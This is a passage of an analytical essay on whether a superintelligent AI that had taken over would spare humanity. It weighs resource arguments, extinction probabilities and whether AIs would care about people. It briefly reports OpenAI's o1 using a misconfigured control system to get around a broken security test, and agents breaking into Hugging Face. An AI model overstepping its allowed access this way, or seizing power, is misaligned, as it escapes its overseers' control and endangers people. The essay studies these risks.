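Restrepo is more optimistic about living standards. He argues that workers as a group could not end up worse off than before AGI, because they could always set up a "no-AGI zone" and carry on producing in the old way. If their total wages outside the zone were lower than the value of what they could produce inside it, moving people into the zone would raise output, which cannot happen in an economy that is already efficient. The argument depends on labour and computing power being the only scarce resources. If land and energy are scarce too, the zone has to compete with the AGI economy for them.

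He answers that AGI would help expand the supply of such resources. Even if it didn't, he adds in a footnote, wages and the returns to land and other scarce factors would together still rise, and "we own these other factors just as we own labor". That reassurance applies to people collectively, and someone who owned no land might not be able to pay the rent. It also assumes that everyone's property rights survive. His model assumes an efficient market, which rules out robbery, so we cannot use it to determine whether a superintelligence would prefer to trade with people or take what they own.

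Thompson and colleagues consider the gains to workers much less certain than Restrepo does. Materials such as rare earths might still limit growth, and the owners of AI firms might gain so much political power that workers were no longer paid the full value of their work. They also argue that an economy could stop depending on people before computers could do every job, because computers would only have to do enough kinds of work to keep output rising. The process could still be slow. They cite an estimate that, for some computer-vision tasks that computers can already do, employing people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. A superintelligence might speed up automation by designing cheaper systems.

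### Living on property

People who could live off what they own would not necessarily be ruined if their labour became useless. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that money and prices would survive the replacement of human labour, because many separate buyers and sellers use them to learn what is scarce. The essay makes an exception for a single AI that plans the whole economy, and a lone superintelligence might do this.

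Even in a market, owning capital might not be enough to protect people. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) compares today's owners with the landowners of the Industrial Revolution. Industrialists started with much less capital, but factories earned higher returns than land and were far easier to expand, so the industrialists soon became richer than the landowners. Owners of present-day companies could fall behind in the same way if AI creates new kinds of capital. They might still have enough to live on, though, as landowners with poor returns could still live off their estates as long as the courts upheld their titles.

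*Give AIs a stake in the future* therefore treats the survival of laws, contracts and property rights as humanity's entire stake in a world where AIs outcompete people economically. It proposes to make working within the existing system worthwhile for AIs. AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026) similarly argues that AIs with property of their own would not kill or rob humans, because doing so would undermine a system that was extremely valuable to them. An AI that helped to rob people might fear being robbed next. In the condition for trade, this raises *F*, the cost of taking.

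*Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* objects to changing a few numbers in an economic model while assuming that the structure of society stays much the same, and calls most economic modelling of the period after AGI irrelevant or actively misleading. That seems too harsh on Restrepo's account of wages, which follows from the cost of replacing workers and doesn't depend on who owns the computers. The objection is stronger against the hope that people could live off their property, because that depends on courts and governments continuing to enforce people's property claims when humans no longer do the work.

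Assadi's argument at least gives a reason why AIs might want those claims enforced. It applies only if there are many AIs, none strong enough to do without the others' restraint, and they could not simply agree to leave humans out. Groups of people have made such agreements before. British settlers in Tasmania, a case AXRP also discusses, took the island from its Aboriginal inhabitants while respecting property among themselves. If the AIs could not exclude humans in this way, people would be safe because the AIs needed protection from one another, whether or not humans still had work to do.

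## Would it leave humans alone?

An AI that had no use for humans might still leave them alone if it could get everything it wanted elsewhere. Those who accept the resource premise (5), that the AI would neither take nor ruin what humans live on, usually point to the size of space. Yudkowsky answered them in 2024, in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*.

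### The case from the size of space

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber made the optimistic case in a keynote address reported in TelecomTV's *Moonshot*. He expects AIs to realise that most resources are in space rather than in "our thin film of biosphere". Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. In *AI's Will Save Us All*, the physicist Tipler (2015) argues that AIs are suited to living away from Earth, while humans and all other animals are not. If so, AIs and humans might not want to live in the same places.

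The Sun has about 330,000 times the mass of Earth, and the other planets together have more than 400 times. The main asteroid belt has less than a thousandth of Earth's mass, but its metals aren't buried under thousands of kilometres of rock, as those in Earth's core are.

The argument is stronger if it also counts what an AI would lose by taking things. One commenter in the online discussion of *The Sun is big* notes that people would fight hard against an AI that tried to take them apart for their atoms. Laws and norms would stand in its way, and other AIs might distrust it afterwards. It would gain very little, because atoms from elsewhere would do almost as well. A rational agent acts only if it gains more than it loses, so killing people might not be worth doing even if it took few resources. In the condition for trade, *F*, what the AI would lose by seizing people's resources, could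 be larger than *R*, what those resources are worth, even if both were tiny.

*The Limits to AIs* considers a similar division on Earth. According to Gause's law in ecology, two species that depend on the same resource cannot coexist for long in the same place. Trees and the plants above the treeline both live on sunlight, but in different areas. The essay suggests that there might be an "AI treeline" beyond which AIs would gain nothing by expanding. Solar panels work badly under the clouds of tropical rainforests and at latitudes above about 60 degrees, and the supply of copper and silver is limited. The argument might hold for AIs that ran on solar panels on the ground, but a superintelligence would probably find other energy sources, and its pollution would spread past the treeline.

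### A gap in the shell

Yudkowsky starts from almost the same figure as Schmidhuber. He imagines an AI that builds a Dyson shell, a layer of collectors that surrounds the Sun and captures all its light. To keep Earth lit, the AI would have to leave a gap.

The size of the gap follows from simple geometry. By the time sunlight has travelled a distance *d* from the Sun, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4π*d*². Earth, with radius *R*, blocks a disc with an area of π*R*². Its share of the light is therefore

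π*R*² / 4π*d*² = *R*² / 4*d*².

With *R* at 6.4 × 10⁶ metres and *d* at 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres, Earth's share of the Sun's output is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 2.2 billion. Yudkowsky compares it to $77 out of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion. Arnault would not miss the money, but that doesn't mean he will give it to you. An AI that left a gap for Earth's sunlight would have slightly less energy for everything else it wanted, and if it had no interest in Earth, it would have no reason to leave one.

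Some commenters on the essay thought the comparison unfair, because Arnault would need over $600 billion to give $77 to everyone alive, whereas humanity would be asking the AI for only one planet. Yudkowsky had already partly answered this in the essay. If Arnault spent $77 on things at random, he would run out of money before he reached three billion of them, and there are far more than three billion things he could spend it on. His wealth alone would be very unlikely to lead him to any particular one.

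Another commenter replied that people would only be asking to keep something they already had. That matters to most humans, who think it worse to take something than to refuse to give it. For an indifferent AI, the difference is purely practical, since it would have to build the panel that closed the gap. It would compare the panel's output with the resources needed to build it, as it would for every other panel in the shell, and a planet behind the panel would not change the result.

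Yudkowsky argues only that the solar system's large size gives an indifferent AI no reason to spare Earth, and he seems to be right on that narrow point. An AI that cared about people a little might spare Earth even at some loss to itself, but Yudkowsky says developers can't make an AI care in that way, which he treats as a separate and longer argument.

### Death as a by-product

An AI could kill people without deciding anything about them. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect." In *But why would the AI kill us?* he describes two ways this could happen.

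The AI might burn the biosphere, including people, for its chemical energy. Soares recalls that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as sunlight delivers to that area in a day, though he hasn't done the calculation for years. If his figure held for the whole planet, burning all life on Earth would yield about as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun in ten days. The Sun emits that much in total in less than a thousandth of a second.

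The energy in the biosphere would be almost nothing to an AI that already had the Sun, but it would be worth more at the start, before the AI had collectors in space. In the *Transcript* of a session on the podcast Bankless, Yudkowsky says that an AI could colonise the universe slightly earlier if it used up the energy on Earth's surface as it left. Soares adds that a faster start would let it reach galaxies that the expansion of the universe will otherwise carry out of range. The AI could use both the biosphere and the Sun, so it would only need to get more energy out of the biosphere than it spent collecting it.

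A superintelligence might enclose the Sun and freeze Earth. Yudkowsky says the shell would turn sunlight into infrared, so some warmth might still reach Earth, but plants cannot live on infrared and nearly all other life depends on plants.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied to Soares in a comment that he thinks both of these routes matter much less than ordinary industrial damage. In his view, an AI that expanded industry as fast as it could would wreck the human habitat and kill many people incidentally. He finds a ruined climate much more plausible than a Dyson shell.

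Some rough arithmetic supports him. Human industry and transport release about 20 terawatts of heat, while Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. After ten doublings in the size of industry, that heat would reach about 20,000 terawatts. If the energy came from nuclear fusion, or from any source other than sunlight Earth would have absorbed anyway, the planet would have to radiate a sixth more heat than it does now. It would need to be roughly ten degrees Celsius warmer to do so, before counting the effects of melting ice or extra water vapour. Ten doublings would take a decade if industry doubled every year, or less than a year if it doubled every month, and would not require building anything in space first.

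*Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, compares humans to chimpanzees. Both species of chimpanzee are endangered because people want the land and wood in their forests, even though many people work to protect them and hardly anyone wants them dead. People have plenty of land elsewhere, but they can use that land and clear the forests too. Humans would be in a worse position because the AI would start out on Earth. Even if it planned to do most of its work in space, it would have to build its first factories and rockets here, and the easiest way to do so might leave the planet uninhabitable.

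The most serious difficulty for the resource premise is that, although the size of space might make Earth unimportant to an AI in the long run, people would have to survive the short run first.

### What it would cost to spare people

Keeping people alive would take little energy. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, or about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that falls on Earth. Growing the food would take more. If crops turned 1% of sunlight into food energy, people would need about one part in 2,000. Yudkowsky uses his figure to argue, against the optimists, that people's survival would depend on whether an AI wanted to keep them alive and not on the size of the solar system, since part of Earth's sunlight would be enough.

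The larger drawback for an AI is probably delay, because it would have to expand more slowly to avoid ruining Earth. Christiano guesses that keeping Earth liveable would delay it by closer to a month than a year. He notes that the delay would be hours or days on the views common at MIRI, where people expect much faster progress. He estimates that an AI could gain, in total, between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources by killing humanity.

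Ryan Greenblatt reaches similar figures in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He thinks keeping people physically alive would probably delay the AI by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, so it would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. It would lose more by preserving Earth itself, but probably still less than a billionth. It would lose the least, perhaps a trillionth, by scanning people's brains and running them as software (uploading).

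| What the AI does | What it gives up | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves Earth its sunlight | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output | Yudkowsky |
| Supplies 8 billion bodies with 100 watts each | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output, before losses in growing food | Calculated from Yudkowsky |
| Does not kill humanity | 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁹ of its resources | Christiano |
| Preserves Earth | Probably under 10⁻⁹ of long-run resources | Greenblatt |
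| Keeps people physically alive | Well under 10⁻⁹ of long-run resources | Greenblatt |
| Keeps people only as uploads | Perhaps 10⁻¹² of long-run resources | Greenblatt |

The first two rows are shares of one star's output, and the others are shares of everything the AI could ever use. Our galaxy alone has more than 100 billion stars, so an AI that expected to use many of them would lose a far smaller share of its resources by leaving the gap in the shell than Yudkowsky's figure suggests.

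A rough calculation shows why even a delay would put so little of the universe out of reach. Because the universe is expanding, something that left today at nearly the speed of light could only ever reach galaxies that are now within about 16 billion light years. Each year of waiting brings that limit about one light year closer. Volume depends on the cube of distance, so the reachable volume shrinks by about three parts in 16 billion a year, or roughly one part in five billion. A month's delay would shrink it by about one part in 60 billion, which falls within Christiano's range.

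Christiano's and Greenblatt's figures are guesses. Christiano writes that he hasn't thought about the question very much, and Greenblatt calls his notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative. The length of the delay is the weakest part, since nobody knows how a superintelligence would build things or how much care it would have to take.

How much a delay matters also depends on what the AI wants. A month might matter a lot to an AI that valued next month's results much more than those of the distant future, or to one racing against others. Christiano points out that going a few days faster adds little to the total that all AIs can reach but can give one of them a much larger share. He thinks this kind of conflict is the most likely reason an AI would wipe out humanity after taking over.

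Some of the options that require an AI to give up less would not leave people alone. Greenblatt observes that an AI with only a very slight reason to keep people alive might put them in a shelter while it boiled the oceans. It would have to build and maintain the shelter, so its plans would still include people. For people to keep living as they do now, the AI would have to preserve Earth, which is the option on Greenblatt's list that requires it to give up the most.

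Greenblatt thinks sparing people would take very few resources, but he agrees with Yudkowsky about a fully indifferent AI. If AIs held effectively all power and had no motive to keep humans alive, he expects that everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. For AI takeovers in general, he estimates a chance of about 25% that industrial expansion would kill a large fraction of humanity and 15% that it would kill everyone. These estimates are lower because he thinks most such AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive.

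### Would an AI always want more?

All of this assumes that at least one AI would want more energy and matter than it could get without disturbing people. Yudkowsky acknowledges the assumption and offers several arguments for it.

His simplest argument is that even if most AIs had modest aims, developers would keep going until they had one that did not. If OpenAI made an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. Similarly, some people stop working once they have a million dollars, but others, such as Elon Musk, do not. *Can we just make it lazy?*, also from the supplement, adds that customers don't want an AI that is lazy about their requests.

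Yudkowsky argues that training an AI to solve hard problems makes it tenacious. In 2024, OpenAI tested its model o1 on a security exercise that required it to break into a program and retrieve hidden text. A fault in the test kept the program from starting. The model scanned the network, found a badly configured control system, and used it to start a new copy of the program with an instruction to print the text. Yudkowsky compares this with the chess engine Stockfish, which has no feelings about pawns but contests every one because that is how it wins. An engine that won just as often but let its opponent have a pawn or two would be harder to build.

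These examples are good evidence that AI systems persist, but weaker evidence that they seek ever more resources. A system can pursue a goal ruthlessly and still need only limited energy to reach it. OpenAI's o1 took more access than the exercise should have required, but it did so to get the flag, and OpenAI's account ends once it had the flag. Stockfish will compete for a pawn until the game ends, but it has no use for a second chessboard. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 went much further than o1, but they too were trying to complete tests.

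A better argument, which Yudkowsky and Soares make in the supplement, is that an AI will keep seeking resources if even one of its goals has no limit. Suppose it has a hundred goals. It can fully satisfy 99 of them with the output of one power station, but the last improves a little with every extra unit of energy. Once the 99 are satisfied, the AI will use all extra energy for the last goal, however little weight that goal has. Similarly, people don't hoard oxygen, but most would take more money if it were easy to get. The messier an AI's goals, the more likely it is that at least one has no limit.

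Doubt can also lead an AI to use more energy. Even an AI whose only goal was to paint a particular car red could use more energy to check that the car was really red, and then to build defences so that nobody could ever repaint it. If it expected to guard the car for millions of years, it might build defences against aliens.

Designers might try to build a satisficer, an AI that accepts any plan whose expected result passes some threshold, without looking for the best one. Yudkowsky objects that building a maximiser, a second AI that does look for the best plan, would also pass the threshold. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, he and Soares give the example of a very lazy person who gets the chance to create a hard-working servant. They predict that training against excessive effort would produce only a superficial fix, which would not survive as the AI became more capable and modified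 itself. The satisficer argument by itself does not show that the AI would build a maximiser, because doing the job and stopping is also an acceptable plan, and a satisficer has no reason to prefer either.

There are also reasons to expect some AIs to have limited aims. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) considers an AI that cares only about its own survival, its reward signal, or an enormous but finite task. Such an AI would gain very little from one more planet. Greenblatt suggests that some AIs might not want to expand quickly, perhaps because they dislike change.

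For AIs like these, the effort and risk of taking Earth matter again. Suppose a car-painting AI already had the resources of a thousand planets, and taking Earth might improve its chance of staying safe by one in a trillion. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, it would take Earth if doing so required no effort and carried no risk. But taking Earth would require at least some effort, and even a small risk of trouble could outweigh so small a gain.

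Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that this would protect people only from an AI that set out to take what they had, since an AI could harm people as a by-product of other work unless it made an effort not to. Limited aims can also be very large, and an AI satisfied with one solar system would probably use ours. People would be fairly safe only if the AI could meet its needs without changing the planet much, as it might if it needed only a single power station.

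To be left alone, humans would also need every other powerful AI to have similarly modest aims or be unable to expand. Greenblatt points out that if several AIs had power and only some wanted fast industrial growth, the growth would happen unless the AIs agreed to limit it or the others fought to stop it. A single AI with modest aims could avoid this by preventing anyone from building another, but then people would matter to it because they would be the ones likely to build one.

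## Would it care slightly, and act on it?

Christiano estimates that an AI would lose no more than a billionth of its resources by sparing humanity. If so, a very slight preference for people's survival might be enough for it to spare them. An AI with that preference would value people slightly rather than be indifferent to them, so premise 2 of the sidelining argument would be false. But people's lives might look much the same whether the AI ignored them or valued them just enough to work around them.

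### Christiano and Soares on tiny preferences

In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano argues that sparing people takes so little that even a tiny preference for or against their survival outweighs anything the AI would gain from Earth's resources. A trillionth of what humanity produces in a year is about $100, and he thinks most human societies would pay much more than that to preserve the environment, avoid killing strangers, help aliens, or respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

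He also thinks an AI would quite probably have some preference of this kind. Training forms preferences messily, which is part of why alignment is hard, and humanity would be the civilisation that built the AI and dealt with it from the start. He knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that would justify confidence that an AI would not care at all. He could accept a 50% chance of complete indifference, but not 90%.

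Soares wrote in the essay that making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. He means concern that would last as the AI became far more capable and reflected on its goals. One of his reasons is the "fragility of value", the idea that most of the value is lost if a superintelligence optimises for something even slightly different from what people value. A reader of Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research gives the example of an AI whose trained concern for people leads it only to create crude simulated humans who constantly praise its work.

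In reply to Christiano, Soares says it is moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans, but he doesn't think this means it would spare us. People who preserved the natural world might also want to end the suffering of wild animals, or change nature to suit their own tastes. Similarly, an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might replace actual people with a replica of humanity, improved by its own standards. So Soares and Christiano disagree mainly about what an AI would care about.

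Slight preferences could also be harmful. One commenter on the Redwood Research post lists other things an AI might slightly want for Earth, such as growing its economy, saving its ecosystem or making it beautiful, any of which could kill everyone if the AI pursued a crude measure of it. If a slight wish to preserve people can decide their fate, so can these other wishes. Greenblatt replies that an AI could wreck the planet for such a purpose and still keep people alive using very little of its resources.

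### Cows, fish and paperclips

Christiano's main evidence that such concern can arise is that humans have it. In the discussion of another essay by Soares, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, he writes that people care a little about what weaker creatures want, even creatures with no power at all. He thinks people care about how cows look but also, a little, about whether actual cows get what they want. If they cared only about looks, they might be just as happy with some better-designed cow-shaped object.

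Soares restates the argument in numbers. Humans are the only minds of this kind anyone has seen, and they turned out to care, so the chance that another kind of mind would care might start at about 50%. The peculiarities of human history might lower that chance to 10%, but shouldn't lower it to 0.1%.

Yudkowsky has listed about ten such peculiarities. Humans needed to trade favours, for instance, and they understand one another through empathy. Christiano thinks a long list weakens Yudkowsky's case. If many separate influences each made humans a little kinder, other minds would probably have some of their own, and it would be surprising if humans had an unusually large share. AI systems also learn to imitate people, many of whom are kind.

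Soares doubts that humans are kind in the way the argument requires. If he could satisfy the preferences of every fish for $5, he might do it. But he would rather spend the $5 on satisfying them in a way that eventually taught the fish the meaning of friendship, which is not among their preferences. Another participant loathes factory farming and would give up much of their own resources to end it, yet would not mind a future with no chickens, so this kind of concern would not reliably protect chickens.

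Christiano replies that most people would try something else if they found that a creature hated their help. Only unusual helpers, such as some utilitarians, might continue with a plan that the creature considered as bad as being murdered. This is a fair description of ordinary kindness, and unlike fish, people could tell an AI what they wanted.

The AI's concern might still change as it thought about its values. One participant argues that special concern for whoever happens to exist depends on a bias towards the status quo. An AI that overcame this bias might prefer other possible minds that seemed better to it, or take some idealised human-like being as its standard. Another replies that an AI that started with any kindness would foresee this change and steer its development away from it. But a change of values can seem reasonable at every step to the person going through it and still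 horrify everyone else, as happens when some people come to believe that only pleasure matters and their friends are horrified. Christiano doesn't believe that humans would lose 99% of their kindness if they had long enough to reflect, but nobody has been able to check how much kindness would survive such reflection, in humans or in AI.

Existing language models provide some evidence, but people interpret it differently. A reader of *But why would the AI kill us?* asks why models that seem to care more than a little about people don't count against Soares's view. Soares answers that a model that can predict what a caring person would say has shown that it understands human values, and he never doubted that a capable AI would understand them. The reader replies that developers also train models to favour some kinds of text over others, and that models should be easier to train towards human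 concepts if they already understand them.

Soares compares the models to monkeys. Monkeys evolved many habits that spread their genes but no concept of genetic fitness, so nobody could simply direct them to pursue it. A model might similarly have many considerate habits without any general concern for human welfare. The habits are at least some evidence for Christiano's view, but they come from systems much less capable than a superintelligence, and the two men disagree mainly about what would happen to such habits at that level of capability.

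### Respect for those already here

An AI might leave people alone out of respect, without being fond of them. Another commenter on Soares's essay suggests that an AI trained on human culture might come to respect the boundaries of any being whose interests count morally. Such an AI would not want to create humans if none existed, but it would respect the boundaries of existing humans, just as it would respect those of octopus people. The commenter adds that it would not build a successor that ignored this principle, even if doing so would let the successor achieve more.

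This kind of slight caring would lead to the outcome most like the sidelining scenario, because the AI would do nothing for people except keep off their land. Greenblatt, in the Redwood Research discussion, thinks this kind of caring is reasonably plausible. He says that even people who care mostly about good consequences probably would not kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy, or kill aliens for their resources when leaving them alone would take so little. He accepts that an AI that valued only the final arrangement of matter would not hold back in this way, since it would see humans as merely the first users of their atoms.

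A critic in the same discussion doubts that even humans have this respect for others. The critic imagines people discovering a planet of conscious beings who believe that the morally best future is to build a machine that would turn them all, including their children, into paperclips. The critic predicts that many humans would demand violent intervention, however strongly the inhabitants objected. An AI with its own moral views might find something in human life just as intolerable.

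Van Belle proposes three other reasons why a sentient superintelligence might protect people. It might hope that its own, more advanced successors would treat it as it had treated humans. It might protect any creature that might be able to suffer, as British law does for lobsters and octopuses. Or it might keep humanity as insurance, in case people had qualities that machines couldn't reproduce. Van Belle has high confidence in all three but low confidence that greater sentience would make an AI more moral in general. He acknowledges that there is no empirical evidence for any of the principles.

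The first reason is also weaker than it looks. A superintelligence would probably design its successors, or at least influence their design, and could try to make them care about it directly. The way it treated humans would affect how its successors treated it only if they followed its example.

An AI that cared nothing for people might still spare them because someone else would reward it. It might expect to meet aliens who would trade for living humans or recordings of their brains, or suspect that it was in a simulation whose makers rewarded AIs for being kind. Some writers appeal to acausal trade, in which two civilisations that can never communicate each predict what the other would do and act as though they had made a bargain. Greenblatt thinks it could be enough for even a tiny fraction of civilisations to spend a modest share of their resources on this. Soares finds it plausible that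 an AI would sell stored brains to aliens, but says that one theory of cooperation between distant civilisations has always looked like "mumbojumbo" to him. A commenter compares the argument to Pascal's wager and points out that different gods might want different things, and some buyers might prefer humans frozen as curiosities. In each case, the AI would have a use for people as something to trade, which premise 3 rules out.

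### A slight preference and a small share

Even if an AI slightly preferred that people survive, it might devote all its resources to something it valued much more. A commenter on Greenblatt's post in the Redwood Research discussion compares this to buying fruit. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples, unless they want some variety or get tired of peaches.

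Another reader gives an example of how the answer depends on the amount at stake. Suppose that an AI counts each human death as a loss of 1 and each star it can use for its own purposes as a gain of 1,000. Killing eight billion people would be a loss of 8 billion, so it wouldn't kill them to get the solar system, whose one star is worth 1,000 to it. But if a delay on their account would lose it a galaxy of 100 billion stars, it would kill them, because the galaxy would be worth 100 trillion to it, or 12,500 times as much as their lives. Its concern for them would be the same in both cases. A galaxy might also be less than a billionth of everything the AI could reach.

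Greenblatt replies that he means a different kind of caring, a willingness to give up a certain share of one's resources, perhaps a billionth, even after discovering how rich one is. He agrees that an AI with a fixed amount of concern might let people die because the universe turned out to be so large. A critic thinks it absurd to expect a superintelligence to be as insensitive to scale as humans are. Greenblatt answers that it isn't obvious that every advanced mind would value resources in strict proportion to their quantity.

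Christiano's argument depends on this point because he estimates what the AI would lose as a share of its resources. The AI would therefore have to care enough about people to give up a share of its resources for them, or an absolute amount that is very large by human standards. It could also have a rule against killing that it would not break even to gain galaxies, similar to the way many people think of murder.

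### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, estimates how often a small motive would be enough. His figures assume that misaligned AIs have already seized effectively all power, so they don't include the chance that this never happens.

He thinks there is an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they cared or because someone would reward them. He puts the chance that such a motive would not be enough at about 20%. Impatience or a race between AIs might outweigh it, for example. The chance that a small motive exists and is enough is therefore

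0.85 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.68,

which he rounds to 70%.

He also sees a 30% chance that the motive is large, meaning that the AIs would devote more than a thousandth of their resources to it, which would probably overcome these obstacles. He therefore lowers the 20% to 15%, which changes the result to 0.85 × 0.85, or 72%. In the remaining 28% of cases, industrial expansion would kill a large fraction of humanity. He lowers this figure to about 25% because some AIs might not want to expand quickly.

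Expansion is only one of three causes of death in his estimate.

| Cause | Chance that many people die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| AIs that actively want to kill people or change them beyond recognition | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | No figure, but about 25% of people die on average | 5% |

The figures for the takeover itself assume that industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction. If the three causes are otherwise independent, humanity avoids extinction with a probability of 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 78%. That leaves a 22% chance of extinction, which Greenblatt gives as roughly 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average. Expected deaths are then

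0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35) = 0.51,

or about half of everyone alive. This is an average over very different outcomes, from almost no deaths to extinction.

Greenblatt counts some things as death that others might not, such as altering people's preferences so much that they become very different people, or uploading people who would still object to it after reflection. He doesn't count uploading people who agree to it. The definition matters because uploading would use fewer resources than any other option. Soares says that most people he meets would not regard an upload as themselves.

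The estimate for industrial expansion depends heavily on the 85%. If *p* is the chance that a small motive exists, and the chance that it is enough stays at 85%, expansion kills a large fraction of humanity with a probability of

1 − 0.85*p*.

With *p* at 50%, this is 57.5%. The reader who proposed counting each death as a loss of 1 puts *p* at 10–15% at most. That reader assigns about 1% to concern from training, 1% to acausal trade with other versions of humanity, and 5–10% to the two kinds of trade with aliens. On those figures, expansion would kill a large fraction of humanity in about 90% of cases.

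Another critic reaches a similar figure differently, by expecting a takeover to kill either relatively few people or nearly everyone. This critic puts expected deaths at about 89%, compared with Greenblatt's 50%.

In the later Redwood Research discussion, Greenblatt was somewhat less optimistic. He gave a 35% chance that AIs would care enough about people for their own sake to spend more than one ten-billionth of their resources on keeping them alive. He gave a 75% chance that trade would provide enough incentive, provided that the AIs cared about acausal trade and nobody offered more for something else. He also raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity to perhaps 35%, and put the chance of something effectively like extinction at around 25%.

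With these newer figures, much of his optimism comes from trade. If the AIs' own concern were the only motive, *p* would be 35%, and the formula above would give a 70% chance of a large fraction of humanity dying. If the incentive to trade were also present 75% of the time, independently of the AIs' own concern, *p* would be about 84%, almost the same as his original figure. But Greenblatt agrees that the two are not independent, because both are more likely if kindness is common among minds.

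All of these numbers are judgements, because nobody has observed an AI takeover or tested a theory of what a superintelligence would value. The arithmetic shows which assumptions matter most, but it doesn't make them more reliable. Informed people who had read the same argument gave values of *p* from below 15% to 85%, so the evidence does little to settle the question.

### Would it notice people?

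People could also be irrelevant to a superintelligence because it doesn't notice them, just as the person crossing the field might prefer not to step on the ants but never look down. In *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025) argue that a superintelligence would overlook people because it would be so much more intelligent. They write that humans would still be competitors to an AI with an IQ of 200, but "At 1000, we become invisible." They equate an IQ of 1000 with a million times the human ability to solve problems and conclude that humans would be "computationally irrelevant".

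The numbers don't support this. An IQ score describes how someone compares with other people, and on the usual scale 1,000 would be 60 standard deviations above the average, far beyond what any test could measure. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane themselves describe IQ as a limited measure. More importantly, having a small share of the world's problem-solving ability doesn't mean getting a small share of anyone's attention. They also suggest that an AI might treat humanity as a "negligible, even counterproductive" factor, but an AI would have to account for people who were getting in its way.

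Human interest in ants doesn't fit the claim either. Scientists have named more than 14,000 species of ant, and some researchers study nothing else. People paid much less attention to ants a thousand years ago, when the gap in knowledge between humans and ants was narrower and there were no microscopes or universities. As people learned more, they had more time and better tools for studying creatures that barely affected their lives.

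Most people ignore ants most of the time because they can attend to only a few things at once and usually have something more pressing to do. An AI would not have this limit, since it could run another copy of itself to watch something else. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that several superintelligent AIs could police every human using little energy compared with what human bodies need.

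It is also hard to see how a superintelligence could be unaware of people if it had learned from their writing and started out on their computers. Engineers, by contrast, don't learn engineering from ants. A wider gap would make it easier for the AI to attend to people but wouldn't give it a reason to, so premise 6 still depends on people being of no value, use or danger to it. Attention wouldn't necessarily protect people, since researchers often kill ants in order to study them.

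The more realistic worry is that an AI might know all about people, slightly prefer that they live, and never act on that preference. Greenblatt raises this in the Redwood Research post as one reason a small motive might not be enough. He observes that people and organisations almost never do well at serving priorities that are extremely small, take very few resources, and are separate from their other work. Someone has to notice the opportunity, decide what to do and arrange it, and that can take more effort than the result is worth to them. For example, many people would rather that worms didn't dry out on the pavement after rain, but few go outside to move them.

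Human spending is weaker evidence than Christiano suggests that an AI would act on a very faint preference. Societies spend far more than $100 a year on odd causes mainly because a few of their members care a great deal. A trillionth of a $50,000 income is a tiny fraction of a cent, and nobody makes separate decisions about sums that small. If there were many AIs with different values, a few might care about people enough to act for the rest. A single AI with one very faint preference would be more like a person who feels sorry for worms but does nothing to help them.

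Greenblatt nevertheless thinks it unlikely that AIs would slightly want to keep people alive, know that they wanted this, and fail to act on it. AIs planning a huge industrial expansion might be better than people at attending to small priorities. They could make one decision for all of humanity, which would take trivial effort compared with the project itself. A commenter in the Redwood Research discussion suggests another difficulty: an AI might have a nearly endless number of equally small concerns. If it gave a billionth of its resources to each, it could provide for at most a billion of them, and humanity might not be among them.

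### Aligning humans with ants

An AI could pay close attention to people, want to serve them, and still get their interests badly wrong. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Conitzer explores this by reversing the usual comparison. He imagines that ants have somehow got humans to do what ants want, as the ants' own concepts define it, and tells the story in seven short memoirs by the humans. He assumes that each kind of alignment is technically possible and asks whether the ants should be pleased with it.

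In the first memoir, the humans devotedly build bridges for the colonies and spear anteaters, which are jobs an ant might understand. Then the ants begin to die of a disease. The humans have never studied disease, because no ant could have asked them to, so they carry on with their other work while the colonies collapse.

The humans in the second memoir have more freedom and get their satisfaction from killing anteaters near ant colonies. So they breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them beside the colonies to spear them. Some ants get eaten, which saddens the humans. The ants could not have foreseen anteater farms, and nobody could explain the farms to them even now. In many stories about misaligned AI, by contrast, people can see afterwards that they gave the machine a foolish instruction.

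In the next three memoirs, restrictions on what the humans may do make them safer, but a fungus destroys many colonies in each. In one, the humans can study whatever they like in their spare time, and they identify the fungus, but they still do only their old jobs for the ants. In another, they may only give the ants information, and ants can't understand infectious disease. In the third, they may do only what an ant would recognise, so they steer infected ants away from the nest but may not develop an antifungal. The restrictions that might prevent anteater farms also stop the humans from giving the help the ants most need.

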